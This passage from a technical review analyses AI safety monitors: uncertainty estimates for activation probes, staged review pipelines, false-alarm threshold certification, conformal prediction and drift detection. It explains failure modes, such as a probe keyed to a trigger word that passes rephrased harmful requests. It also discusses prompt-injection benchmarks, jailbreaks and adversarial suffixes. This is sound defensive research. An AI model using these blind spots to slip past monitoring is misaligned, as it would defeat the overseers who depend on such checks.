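Li and colleagues object to Bayesian methods and ensembles because their epistemic uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, even for unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited pictures of cats and dogs, a Bayesian classifier would have no uncertainty left about its weights, and so no epistemic uncertainty about any input. That would include a picture of an aeroplane, even though it would be as unfamiliar as before.

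*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives an extreme example in which only two functions are possible and they differ at every input. Data from a small region can reveal which function is correct, and this removes the uncertainty everywhere.

One reply is that uncertainty disappears only where the data determine the answer. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) prove a simple case in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. If an input entry is zero in every training example, and the prior treats the weights attached to it as independent of the other weights, those weights keep their prior distribution. For instance, the corner pixels are always black in a standard collection of handwritten digits, so training on these digits never reduces the uncertainty about the weights for those pixels. D'Angelo and Henning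 conclude that the prior determines whether Bayesian uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs, because an RBF kernel preserves uncertainty in every direction and other priors do not.

In real activations, though, few directions have exactly zero variance. For a Bayesian linear probe with prior variance 1 and label noise of variance 1, n training examples reduce the variance of the weight in a given direction to 1/(1 + nc), where c is the variance of the training activations in that direction. With c = 0.0001, 500 examples leave 95% of the prior variance, but a million leave only 1%. A monitor trained on a few hundred examples is therefore far from the limit that worries Li and colleagues, but one trained on millions is not.

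Shrinking uncertainty also harms detection less than it seems to. Once a linear probe has plenty of training data, adding more shrinks its epistemic variance by nearly the same proportion for every input. The variance still ranks inputs as Mahalanobis distance does, so the operator only has to lower the threshold. Li and colleagues found that detection got worse with more data when they applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to an image classifier. But they scored inputs by averaged confidence, which turns into ordinary confidence as the variance shrinks. Detection based on the variance itself would probably have worsened less, although it would still have had the weaknesses of Mahalanobis distance.

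### A trigger word and a faint meaning

A small example shows when the reply works and when it fails. Suppose a probe receives activations with two entries, one for the meaning of a request and one for a trigger word such as "kill". In training, the word appears in all of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones, so harmful requests lie at (1, 1) with label 1 and harmless ones at (−1, −1) with label −1. The probe is a Bayesian linear regression with prior variance 1 for each weight, trained on a very large number of observations.

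The data fix the sum of the two weights at 1 but do not determine how it is divided between them. The mean weights are (0.5, 0.5). Suppose a harmful request arrives without the trigger word, at (1, −1). Both values are familiar, and only their combination is new. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) puts such inputs in a separate category because we can hope that a model will generalise to them. The probe predicts 0 with a variance of 2, which correctly shows that even unlimited training data do not determine the answer for this input.

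Now suppose the base model encodes meaning at a tenth of the strength. Harmful training requests lie at (0.1, 1) and harmless ones at (−0.1, −1), and the mean weights become about (0.1, 0.99). A harmful request without the trigger word, at (0.1, −1), gets a prediction of −0.98 with a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. The probe is confidently wrong, since the true label of 1 is about ten standard deviations from its prediction.

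The training data are just as ambiguous as before, because a probe that used only meaning and one that used only the trigger word would both fit them perfectly. But the meaning probe would need a weight of 10, which is extremely improbable under the prior, while the trigger-word probe would need a weight of 1. The prior therefore favours the trigger word.

For any strength s, the prediction is −(1 − s²)/(1 + s²) and the variance is 4s²/(1 + s²):

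| Strength of meaning | Prediction | Variance | Standard deviations from the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 0.32 | −0.81 | 0.37 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | −0.98 | 0.04 | 10 |

Other methods can fail here too. The request at (0.1, −1) lies only 0.2 from a typical harmless one, so a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and a length scale of 1 predicts −0.97, also with a variance of 0.04. In this example, familiar inputs have a variance near 0, so an operator could set a threshold low enough to flag this request. But real activations have thousands of other entries. If these give ordinary requests variances between 0.2 and 0.6, an extra 0.04 will go unnoticed.

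Mahalanobis distance behaves differently, because multiplying an entry by a constant does not change the distance. It depends on how much the meaning value normally varies among requests with the same trigger value. A difference of 0.2 is very unusual if the standard deviation is 0.02, but ordinary if it is 0.2. Shrinkage makes the score depend on scale again, since it adds the same variance in every direction.

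Uncertainty helps only if the activations contain the distinguishing feature at a scale the method can detect. The prior sets that scale for a Bayesian linear probe, the length scale sets it for an RBF kernel, and normal variation sets it for Mahalanobis distance.

Even a strong feature may not make the probe uncertain about an unfamiliar input. In the version with full-strength meaning, suppose both entries also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, regardless of the label. With 10,000 examples and label noise of variance 1, the variance at (1, −1) falls from 2 to 0.02. The random variation covers the direction in which meaning and trigger word disagree, which leaves little uncertainty about the probe's weights even though the training set still contains no harmful request without the word.

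### How faint are real features?

Networks represent some features much more weakly than others, even when they compute all of them perfectly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both without error. According to a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one about 5%.

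In the table above, a tenfold difference in variance corresponds to a strength of about 0.32, where the prediction is wrong by three standard deviations. Part of the gap arose because the networks learned the easy property first, and training them on the hard property first narrowed the gap. A trigger word is presumably easier to represent than harmful intent, so a similar gap is plausible in language models, but these experiments did not measure it.

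The strength of a feature can also change with the wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studied how well activations separate true statements from false ones. The researchers altered the statements with typos, unusual word order or translation, and used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar the results were to the language model. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the wording was not unfamiliar to the probes. Separation still got worse as perplexity rose in all four model families. It also got worse on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

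If harmfulness behaves like truth, its signal may weaken when the wording is new. An unfamiliarity score might still detect the odd wording, because typos and foreign words presumably leave their own traces in the activations, but it would then flag oddly worded requests whether or not they were harmful.

Models do not always prefer strong features. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built datasets in which one feature predicted the label better and another had a larger amplitude. Networks with hidden layers often relied on the larger feature even though it was less predictive, but linear models showed little of this bias. The two features sometimes disagreed in these datasets, so a model could learn which one was more predictive. Scale therefore matters most for a linear probe when the training data don't show which feature predicts better,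 as when meaning and trigger word always occur together.

### Predicting errors instead of origins

Another reply to Li and colleagues is that a monitor only needs to detect when its verdict is wrong, not identify where the input came from. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should test detectors on whether they catch the inputs a model misclassifies, which they describe as outside the model's scope.

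They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using each image's true origin, and tested it with two networks and 27 unfamiliar collections. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, every prediction on them was wrong by definition, so the detector caught all of those errors. It still missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases, because the networks also made errors on familiar images. It missed more errors when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or adversarial versions of familiar ones. It also rejected many correct predictions on these altered images. For example, moderate brightening reduced one network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, so about four out of five rejections would have been unnecessary.

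The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar requests misses depends on how common those requests are. Suppose a monitor receives a million requests, of which 10,000 are unfamiliar, and is wrong on 1% of the familiar requests and 20% of the unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar requests would catch 2,000 of the monitor's 11,900 errors, or 17%. Of the detector's 10,000 alarms, 8,000 would be for requests the monitor had judged correctly.

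Judging detectors by how well they catch errors can also change which one looks best. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared many confidence scores for image classifiers across a wide range of shifts. The classifier's ordinary confidence was the best overall at detecting its errors. Guérin and colleagues also found that the ranking of six detectors changed depending on what they were meant to detect.

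This reply weakens some of Li and colleagues' evidence. The sentence pairs based on image captions use the same three labels as the training data, so the language model may have judged many of them correctly, and failing to flag those as unfamiliar does no harm. The dogs were a harder case because none of the network's three labels could be right. A monitor's two labels, though, always include the right one, and the overlap even helps when a harmless request on a new topic lands among the familiar harmless ones.

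But changing the target does not help detect the trigger-word probe's error. The probe's variance is low and its prediction is far from the boundary, so neither indicates the error. A score that predicts errors from the same activations needs the same distinguishing feature.

### Harmless novelty

A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and raise an alarm over a harmless difference. Suppose the activations in the faint-meaning example have a third entry for language, which is always 0 in training. A harmless request in a new language lies at (−0.1, −1, 5). The probe correctly predicts −1, but the variance is 25 because the third weight still has its prior variance of 1. That is over 600 times the variance of the harmful request that the probe got wrong, so any threshold low enough to catch that error would also flag this correct prediction. The problem occurs in practice too. Feng and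 colleagues' detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations.

In a nonlinear network, a harmless but unfamiliar change to the input can also make the prediction less accurate. Izmailov and colleagues tested an image classifier on heavily pixelated photographs. A Bayesian average over many possible weights was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for ordinary training, although the Bayesian version was over five points better on normal photographs. They attribute such failures to weights that the training data left undetermined and that began to affect the output when the images were pixelated. A Bayesian linear probe avoids this problem because its mean weight is 0 in any direction that the training data didn't cover.

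The two mistakes trade off. D'Angelo and Henning fitted Gaussian processes to data from a repeating pattern. A kernel with repetition built in had about half the test error of an RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low even far from the data, so the uncertainty no longer identified unfamiliar inputs. Assumptions that help a monitor generalise to a new language would also reduce its uncertainty there, which is good only if the assumptions are right.

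### Remedies and their limits

Rescaling can fix the trigger-word probe. If the developer divides each entry by its standard deviation in the training data, (0.1, −1) becomes (1, −1) and the variance returns to 2. Giving the weight for meaning a prior variance of 100 has the same effect. This works because meaning has its own entry. In a real model, meaning may be spread thinly over thousands of entries that mostly vary for other reasons, and dividing by their standard deviations would leave its signal weak. Rescaling every direction, rather than each entry, would strengthen the signal but also amplify noise and harmless differences. Li and colleagues' results suggest that no single choice of directions suits every kind of unfamiliar input.

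Rescaling cannot recover a feature that the activations lack. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) addresses this for image networks by constraining the feature space during training. In its tests, this kept the networks from mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. A monitor's developer usually cannot change the base model, but another layer may contain the missing feature.

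Adding varied data directly reduces the ambiguity. With label noise of variance 1 and meaning at full strength, one harmful training request without the trigger word raises the prediction for such requests from 0 to 0.67. With meaning at a tenth of that strength, it takes 25 such requests to bring the prediction above 0. Adding more examples in which meaning and trigger word agree would not help. The developer therefore has to guess which features might be standing in for harm, and these can be subtle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated statements, apparently because they had learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the training data.

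An "other" class lets a classifier reject inputs, but the classifier needs training examples of what to reject. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes. A monitor's developer could fill an "other" class with ordinary traffic, but a new kind of harm may still resemble the familiar harmless requests more than anything in that class.

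Developers can also check which features a prediction depends on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features the prediction should depend on. A similar check of the faint-meaning probe before deployment would show that 99% of its output on training examples comes from the trigger word. In a real model, developers would first have to work out which directions represent meaning and which represent the word.

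## How does an uncertainty score become a decision in an oversight pipeline?

An unfamiliarity score is useful only if it changes what happens to a request. With a threshold on each score, a monitor sorts requests into four groups, and each group has a sensible default action:

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Low verdict score | Let it pass | Send it to a stronger check |
| High verdict score | Block it or send it for review | Send it to a stronger check with priority |

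The stronger check is usually a language model that reads the text, and sometimes a person. A check trained on the same examples as the monitor would be a poor choice because it may be extrapolating on the same inputs. Automatic blocking makes sense only for familiar requests, where the training data support the verdict. A high verdict score on an unfamiliar request could mean a new kind of harm or a harmless message in a new language, so the request should get a quick second check.

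Some harmful requests will still pass. The trigger-word probe, for example, gave a harmful request low verdict and unfamiliarity scores. The operator can estimate how often this happens by sending a random sample of passed requests, say one in a thousand, to the stronger check.

### Combining the two scores

Separate thresholds miss requests that come close to both without crossing either. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for a classifier that may abstain, meaning that it declines to give a verdict. It should abstain when

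(1 − a − u)·e + u·ρ > a

Here e is the probability, based on the familiar data, that the most likely label is wrong. The density ratio ρ is p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar), as in the earlier discussion of Bayes' rule. The weight a is the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input, u for answering an unfamiliar one, and 1 − a − u for answering a familiar one wrongly. The weights also reflect how common unfamiliar inputs are. If u is 0, the formula reduces to Chow's rule, which abstains when confidence is below a threshold.

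Let a and u both be 0.1. The best rule abstains on a request with ρ = 0 when e exceeds 0.125, and on a request with e = 0 when ρ exceeds 1. A request with e = 0.08 and ρ = 0.5 is below both limits, but the rule still abstains because the total, 0.064 + 0.05 = 0.114, exceeds 0.1.

*SCOD* (2024) also finds that the best boundary is a straight line in the plane of the two scores. It proves that no method can reliably learn this boundary from familiar data alone without further assumptions, because ρ depends on what the unfamiliar data look like. The paper's method also uses an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a monitor's operator already has as live traffic. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) instead combines the classifier's confidence with a second score computed from the network's features, and sets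 its parameters using familiar data.

This theory fits monitors imperfectly, because it penalises every answer on an unfamiliar input, even a correct one.

Adding the unfamiliarity score to the verdict score, as Feng and colleagues did, has a different drawback, because it treats unfamiliar requests as harmful. False alarms like theirs on Swahili are a serious problem if they block the user, but they require only some extra computation if they just send the conversation to a language model that understands Swahili.

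### Staged review

In staged review, a cheap monitor screens every request, and a more expensive check examines the ones it passes on. McKenzie and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues both tested this with activation probes. So did Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which describes Anthropic's system for stopping conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The three systems pass on different cases:

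| System | Cases the probe passes on | Share passed on | What the second stage does |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Verdict scores closest to the median | 10–100%, varied in the tests | A language model scores the case, and the system averages both scores |
| Kramár and colleagues | Verdict scores between two thresholds | About 8% | A language model decides |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Verdict scores above one threshold | About 5.5% | A language model scores the case, and the system takes a weighted average |

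All three pipelines decide which inputs to check further using only the verdict score, with no separate score for unfamiliarity. McKenzie et al. and Kramár et al. treat a middling score as a sign of uncertainty, while Cunningham et al. send on anything that scores as suspicious. A distant input with a low verdict score, such as (−2, 40) in the earlier two-dimensional example, would therefore probably get no further check.

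McKenzie and colleagues found that combining the probe with a language model beat either alone, except with the strongest language model they tested. With the probe, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that checked 40% of cases did as well as the same model checking every case alone. Adding even a 1-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved results, which suggests that the two make different errors.

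Their routing rule would need to change before deployment. Half the cases in their test collections are high-stakes, so the median score lies near the boundary between the classes. If only 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, the median score would belong to an ordinary harmless request, and the rule would mostly send such requests to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues avoid this problem by setting two thresholds on the score itself. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, those that score above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of requests gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, and a combined system beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. A fiftieth is only 2%, so the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average, or the two figures may describe different thresholds. The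 error bars overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Past a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error, so the probe was evidently right in some cases where Flash was wrong.

For a month from December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring them without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the cases sent on. The full system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language-model classifier on every conversation. Its final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's score and 0.45 on the second classifier's. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model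 classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why averaging works.

When a monitor produces many verdict scores for the same text, the pipeline can use them together. *D²-Monitor* (2026) monitors diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it token by token. It counts the steps at which the probe's score is close to the boundary between the two labels, and passes on cases with a high count. It would therefore not pass on a case where the probe is confidently wrong at every step.

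### Would the second stage help?

Sending a request to a second stage helps only if the second stage is more likely to be right. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples in which routing by the probe's uncertainty goes wrong. In one, a user asks how to damage someone's car and the assistant explains how to ruin the tyres. The probe was confident that this conversation was low-stakes, so the conversation ranked only 100th of 128 for uncertainty and was not sent to the second stage. In the other, the probe correctly gave a wrist scan report a score of 0.05. The uncertainty rule still sent the report to the second-stage language model, which wrongly scored it close to 1.

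Pona and colleagues instead estimate the delegation value, which is the probability the second stage assigns to the correct label minus the probability the probe assigns to it. The correct label is unknown in deployment, so they train another small probe to predict this value from the activations. The system sends a request to the second stage if the predicted value exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on four of McKenzie and colleagues' collections, using a probe on a 1-billion-parameter model. When at most 35% of cases could go to a strong language model, AUROC was 4.0 points (out of 100) higher than with McKenzie and colleagues' rule, and accuracy was 2.8 points higher. When the second stage was a weak model that usually did worse than the probe, the method sent it only about 35% of cases, even when the budget allowed 80%.

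The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the new rule. Pona and colleagues trained the delegation-value probe on 1,380 labelled examples from the same four collections they used for testing, while the safety probe was trained only on synthetic texts. McKenzie and colleagues found that even 32 such examples from the target collection clearly improved a probe. For the strong model, the predicted values were also only loosely related to the true ones, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The delegation-value probe would itself be extrapolating on a new kind of request, so it does not replace an unfamiliarity score.

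### The daily load

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day. The verdict threshold flags 1% of them and the unfamiliarity threshold flags a further 2%, so the second stage receives 30,000. If the second stage costs as much per request as the main model, it adds 3% to the cost of the service. If it passes 1% of its requests to human reviewers, they receive 300 cases a day, which take 15 hours to review at three minutes each. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues report, the second stage would receive about 55,000 requests a day and the system would refuse 500.

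The value of the unfamiliarity threshold depends on what it finds as well as its share of this load. Suppose 200 of the million requests are harmful, 150 of kinds the monitor was trained on and 50 of a new kind. The verdict score flags 120 of the familiar kinds and 10 of the new kind, and the unfamiliarity score flags another 20 of the new kind. If the second stage recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives, people see 135 of them among their 300 cases. The unfamiliarity score accounts for two thirds of the second stage's work and only 18 of the 135 detections, but it triples detections of the new kind, from 9 to 27.

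The second stage's load can also change suddenly. If 30,000 of the day's requests arrive in a new language and the monitor flags 98% of them as unfamiliar, that load roughly doubles. The operator needs to decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. Letting the excess pass means the least familiar requests get the weakest oversight, while holding it back slows the service for everyone who uses that language.

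### How many harmless cases certify a threshold?

Operators usually set a threshold by running the monitor on held-out harmless requests, but a threshold that gives few false alarms on a small sample may give many more in deployment. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* works out how many cases are enough. Imagine that the operator collects m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The true FPR can exceed 5% only if all m cases happened to miss the top 5% of harmless scores, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. This is 5.1% for 58 cases and 4.8% for 59, so an operator needs 59 cases to certify a 5% limit with 95% confidence. Stricter limits need many more:

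| Limit on the false positive rate | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are minimum numbers. With only 59 cases, the threshold has to be the highest score among the harmless cases, so the monitor may catch very little. With 100 cases the operator can use the second-highest score, and with 372 the twelfth-highest.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of high-confidence limit with conformal risk control, which needs less data but limits the false positive rate only on average over possible calibration samples. If the threshold is the highest score among n harmless calibration cases, the expected share of harmless cases above it is at most 1/(n + 1), so 19 cases are enough for an average of 5%. But with 19 cases, there can be a 38% chance (0.95^19) that the threshold's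 true rate is above 5%. An operator who will use one threshold for months should care more about that chance than about the average.

Calibration can limit false alarms, but it cannot make a weak score informative. When Schirmer and colleagues allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct mathematical solutions, scores from a model trained to check reasoning caught over 90% of the incorrect ones, while the solving model's own token probabilities caught only about half.

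A statistical test also matters when the target is accuracy. Pona and colleagues wanted their combined system to be at least 80% accurate, and repeated the calibration on 500 random splits of the data. When they chose a threshold that met the target on the calibration data, without a test, the system fell short on new data in 43.6% of trials. Adding a test with a 10% limit on failures reduced this to 5.6%. With the test, however, the method found no acceptable threshold in 34% of trials. When it found one, the system sent an average of 45% of cases to the second stage, compared with 21% without the test.

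### What counts as one case?

A monitor that scores every step of a long agent task has many chances to raise a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate per step, the probability of at least one false alarm over ten independent steps is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over twenty steps it is about 64%. If the steps are not independent, the probability for ten steps can be anywhere from 5% to 50%. To keep the false-alarm rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the operator would need a rate of about 0.5% per step, assuming independence.

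*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* recommends calibrating on whole tasks, using the highest harmless score from each. This accounts for the repeated chances of a false alarm during a task, but a hundred steps from one task then count as a single case. In a test with a web-browsing agent, only 23 independent harmless cases remained, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% limit on false alarms. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the paper correctly does not present the resulting lack of false alarms as a success.

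### A high AUROC with no detections

The same paper tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent's tools return text containing hostile instructions. The monitors read the agent's activations just after it received such text and predicted whether the agent would follow them. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but at a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent behaved unsafely at least once in ten attempts.

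A monitor can have an AUROC of 0.92 and still miss every unsafe case at any threshold that flags only 5% of safe ones. This happens if every unsafe case scores above 92% of the safe cases but below the other 8%. In AgentDojo, the threshold also had to allow for the highest score among a case's safe attempts, which is a stricter requirement than the AUROC reflects. There were slightly fewer unsafe cases than the planned minimum of 40, and the ten repeated attempts were a stress test, so the result doesn't estimate how the monitor would perform in ordinary use.

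Activation monitors can do much better than this. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, a monitor that combined activations with word features had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of high-stakes cases at the threshold for a 5% FPR limit and 74% at the threshold for a 10% limit. That is useful for a first stage. In an exploratory test on another dataset, training a monitor specifically for low FPRs reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% setting from 78% to 81%. A similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced detection from 72% to 57%, so training for a particular FPR limit does not reliably improve detection.

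### Conformal prediction and selective classification

In selective classification, a classifier abstains on some inputs to minimize errors on the rest. The operator sets either the share of inputs on which the classifier may abstain or the accuracy it must reach on those it answers. When a monitor abstains, it sends the request to the second stage.

Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to decide which labels remain plausible for a new input. With a target of 90%, it works as follows:

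1. For each held-out example, compute one minus the probability that the monitor gives to the true label.
2. Find the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed, with a small correction for the sample size.
3. For a new input, list every label whose result does not exceed that value.

The list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true label. It may contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither. The operator can act when the list contains exactly one label and send the other cases on.

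The 90% guarantee applies to all the lists together, though, not to the one-label lists separately. If 500 of 1,000 requests get both labels, those lists always contain the correct one. The other 500 can then include 100 errors without breaking the guarantee, so the monitor could be only 80% accurate on the requests it decides. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* makes the same criticism.

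*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) applies these ideas to activation probes that predict what a language model will do before it writes anything. On malicious and harmless prompts, the probe was confident enough in 83% of cases to predict whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were right. The procedure chooses the lowest confidence threshold that gives 90% accuracy on validation data. Uncorrected choices like this often failed in Pona and colleagues' trials, so the formal conformal guarantee does not carry over.

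Ashok and May also used the probes to skip a model's written reasoning whenever the probes could predict its final answer. On familiar datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average with no loss of accuracy. On datasets absent from training, it cut computation by 81% on average, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The larger reduction suggests that the probes abstained less often on unfamiliar data, where they should have abstained more often. The two averages cover different sets of tasks, so this comparison is rough.

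### Similarity, distance and magnitude

One way to make a classifier abstain on unfamiliar inputs is to build distance into its verdict score. For two classes, an ordinary classifier computes 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the winning class's lead over the other. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* replaces this with

1 / (1 + (2 + q)^(−d·z))

The magnitude z still measures distance from the decision boundary. The similarity q counts how many of the nearest training examples in a row have the predicted label and were also classified correctly. The distance term d compares the input's distance to its nearest training example with the same distances for held-out examples. It is close to 1 for very near inputs and 0 for inputs further away than any held-out example. With z = 2, the ordinary score is always 0.88, while the new score varies:

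| Situation | q | d | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to many correctly classified examples | 50 | 0.8 | 0.998 |
| Close, but the nearest example doesn't support the verdict | 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Far away, with supporting neighbours | 50 | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Further than any held-out example | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The method then looks for a high-reliability region, defined by minimum values for the score and for an adjusted version of q, where expected accuracy is at least 95% for each class. It answers inside this region and abstains elsewhere. The paper suggests automating decisions inside the region and using the score to decide which of the remaining cases to send to people or more expensive models.

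In one test, the classifiers used activations from Phi-3.5, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. The unfamiliar data were social media posts. All the methods aimed for 95% accuracy on the texts they answered:

| Method | Film reviews answered | Accuracy | Social media posts answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence threshold | 84% | 99% | About 10% | 85% |
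| Conformal prediction (APS) | 90% | 98% | About 32% | 68% |
| Bayesian last layer | 82% | 99% | About 7% | 94% |
| Similarity-distance-magnitude | 68% | 99% | Under 2% | 100% |

All four methods worked on film reviews. On the posts, the conformal method answered most often and was wrong about a third of the time. The similarity-distance-magnitude method avoided errors by abstaining on nearly every post. A staged system using it would have sent almost all of the posts to the second stage, which is safe but adds a lot of work if such posts are common. The Bayesian last layer came close to the 95% target and answered a few more posts than the similarity-distance-magnitude method. On a harder task with a larger model, the similarity-distance-magnitude method found no region that met the target and abstained on every input.

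### Calibration data must resemble deployment

The conformal guarantees assume that calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. A new request is then no more likely to have an extreme score than any calibration example was. The 59-case rule makes the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are drawn independently from the deployment distribution. Requests in a new language or about a new kind of harm violate both assumptions. Accuracy can then fall far below the target, as it did on social media posts, where the conformal method reached 68% against a target of 95%.

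Even a subtle change in the inputs can push the false alarm rate above its certified limit. In the AgentDojo tests, two monitors with thresholds certified for a 10% limit flagged 18.7% and 20.0% of the harmless cases, apparently because the calibration and test sets contained different tasks from the same benchmark. According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of a rate of 18.7% or more if the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution.

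An unfamiliarity score has the same limitation, but an operator can still certify how often it flags familiar traffic. With 149 independent familiar requests, the operator can show with 95% confidence that a threshold flags at most 2% of that traffic. The operator can't use familiar requests, however many there are, to estimate what share of unfamiliar ones the threshold will catch. Test sets in new languages or about new harms provide estimates only for those changes. Recalibrating on recent traffic helps once a new kind of request has become common, but the first such requests arrive before any calibration set includes them.

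## What happens when the model or its traffic changes after deployment?

A threshold that worked last month can fail because users start sending different requests, or because the developer updates the base model, which changes the activations even for identical requests. A change in traffic can be too slight to see in any one request, so the operator needs many requests to detect it. After an update, the operator can run stored prompts through the new model and compare the results with the old ones.

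### One request or a whole stream

An unfamiliarity score judges one request at a time, while a stream test compares many recent requests with a reference set. Suppose the unfamiliarity score has a standard deviation of 1 on familiar traffic, and a change in traffic raises its mean by 0.1. For a single request this is useless, because the score separates new traffic from old with an AUROC of only 0.53. But averaging independent scores reduces the random variation:

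| Requests averaged | Standard error of the average | Size of the shift in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

The table's figures are for an operator who knows the old mean exactly. If the operator estimated it from 500 requests, the estimate has a standard error of 0.045, so the shift is at most about 2.2 standard errors, however much new traffic arrives. Kuang and Xia (2026) prove more generally, in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, that a calibration set of fixed size caps the power of every test that makes no assumptions about the distribution.

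Some threats can be detected only by examining many queries together. Each query in an attempt to copy a model through its answers can look ordinary, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whole windows of traffic for such attempts.

An operator needs both a stream test and single-request scores, because a stream test can miss rare harmful requests that single-request scores would catch. If 50 of a day's million requests involve a new kind of harm and each scores three standard deviations above normal, they raise the day's average by only 0.00015 standard deviations, well below the standard error of 0.001.

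### Detecting a shift in live traffic

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried a stream test on two small safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two larger ones, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). All four classify text directly, but the test needs only a stream of scores, so it would also work on an activation monitor.

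Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 texts from one of five shifted collections, most of them harmful. The test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which is the largest difference between two samples in the share of scores below any one value. For example, if 95% of the first scores but only 60% of the latest scores are below 0.2, the statistic is at least 0.35. Leong set the alarm threshold using harmless streams.

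In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alarm came after the shift and a separate harmless stream raised none. The other runs had false alarms; none missed the shift altogether. The table shows the average number of shifted texts before the alarm:

| Shifted texts | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
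| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The larger classifiers were slow on paraphrases and quick on adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to fool DeBERTa), while DeBERTa showed the opposite pattern. The results for long texts are hard to interpret because the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from most of them.

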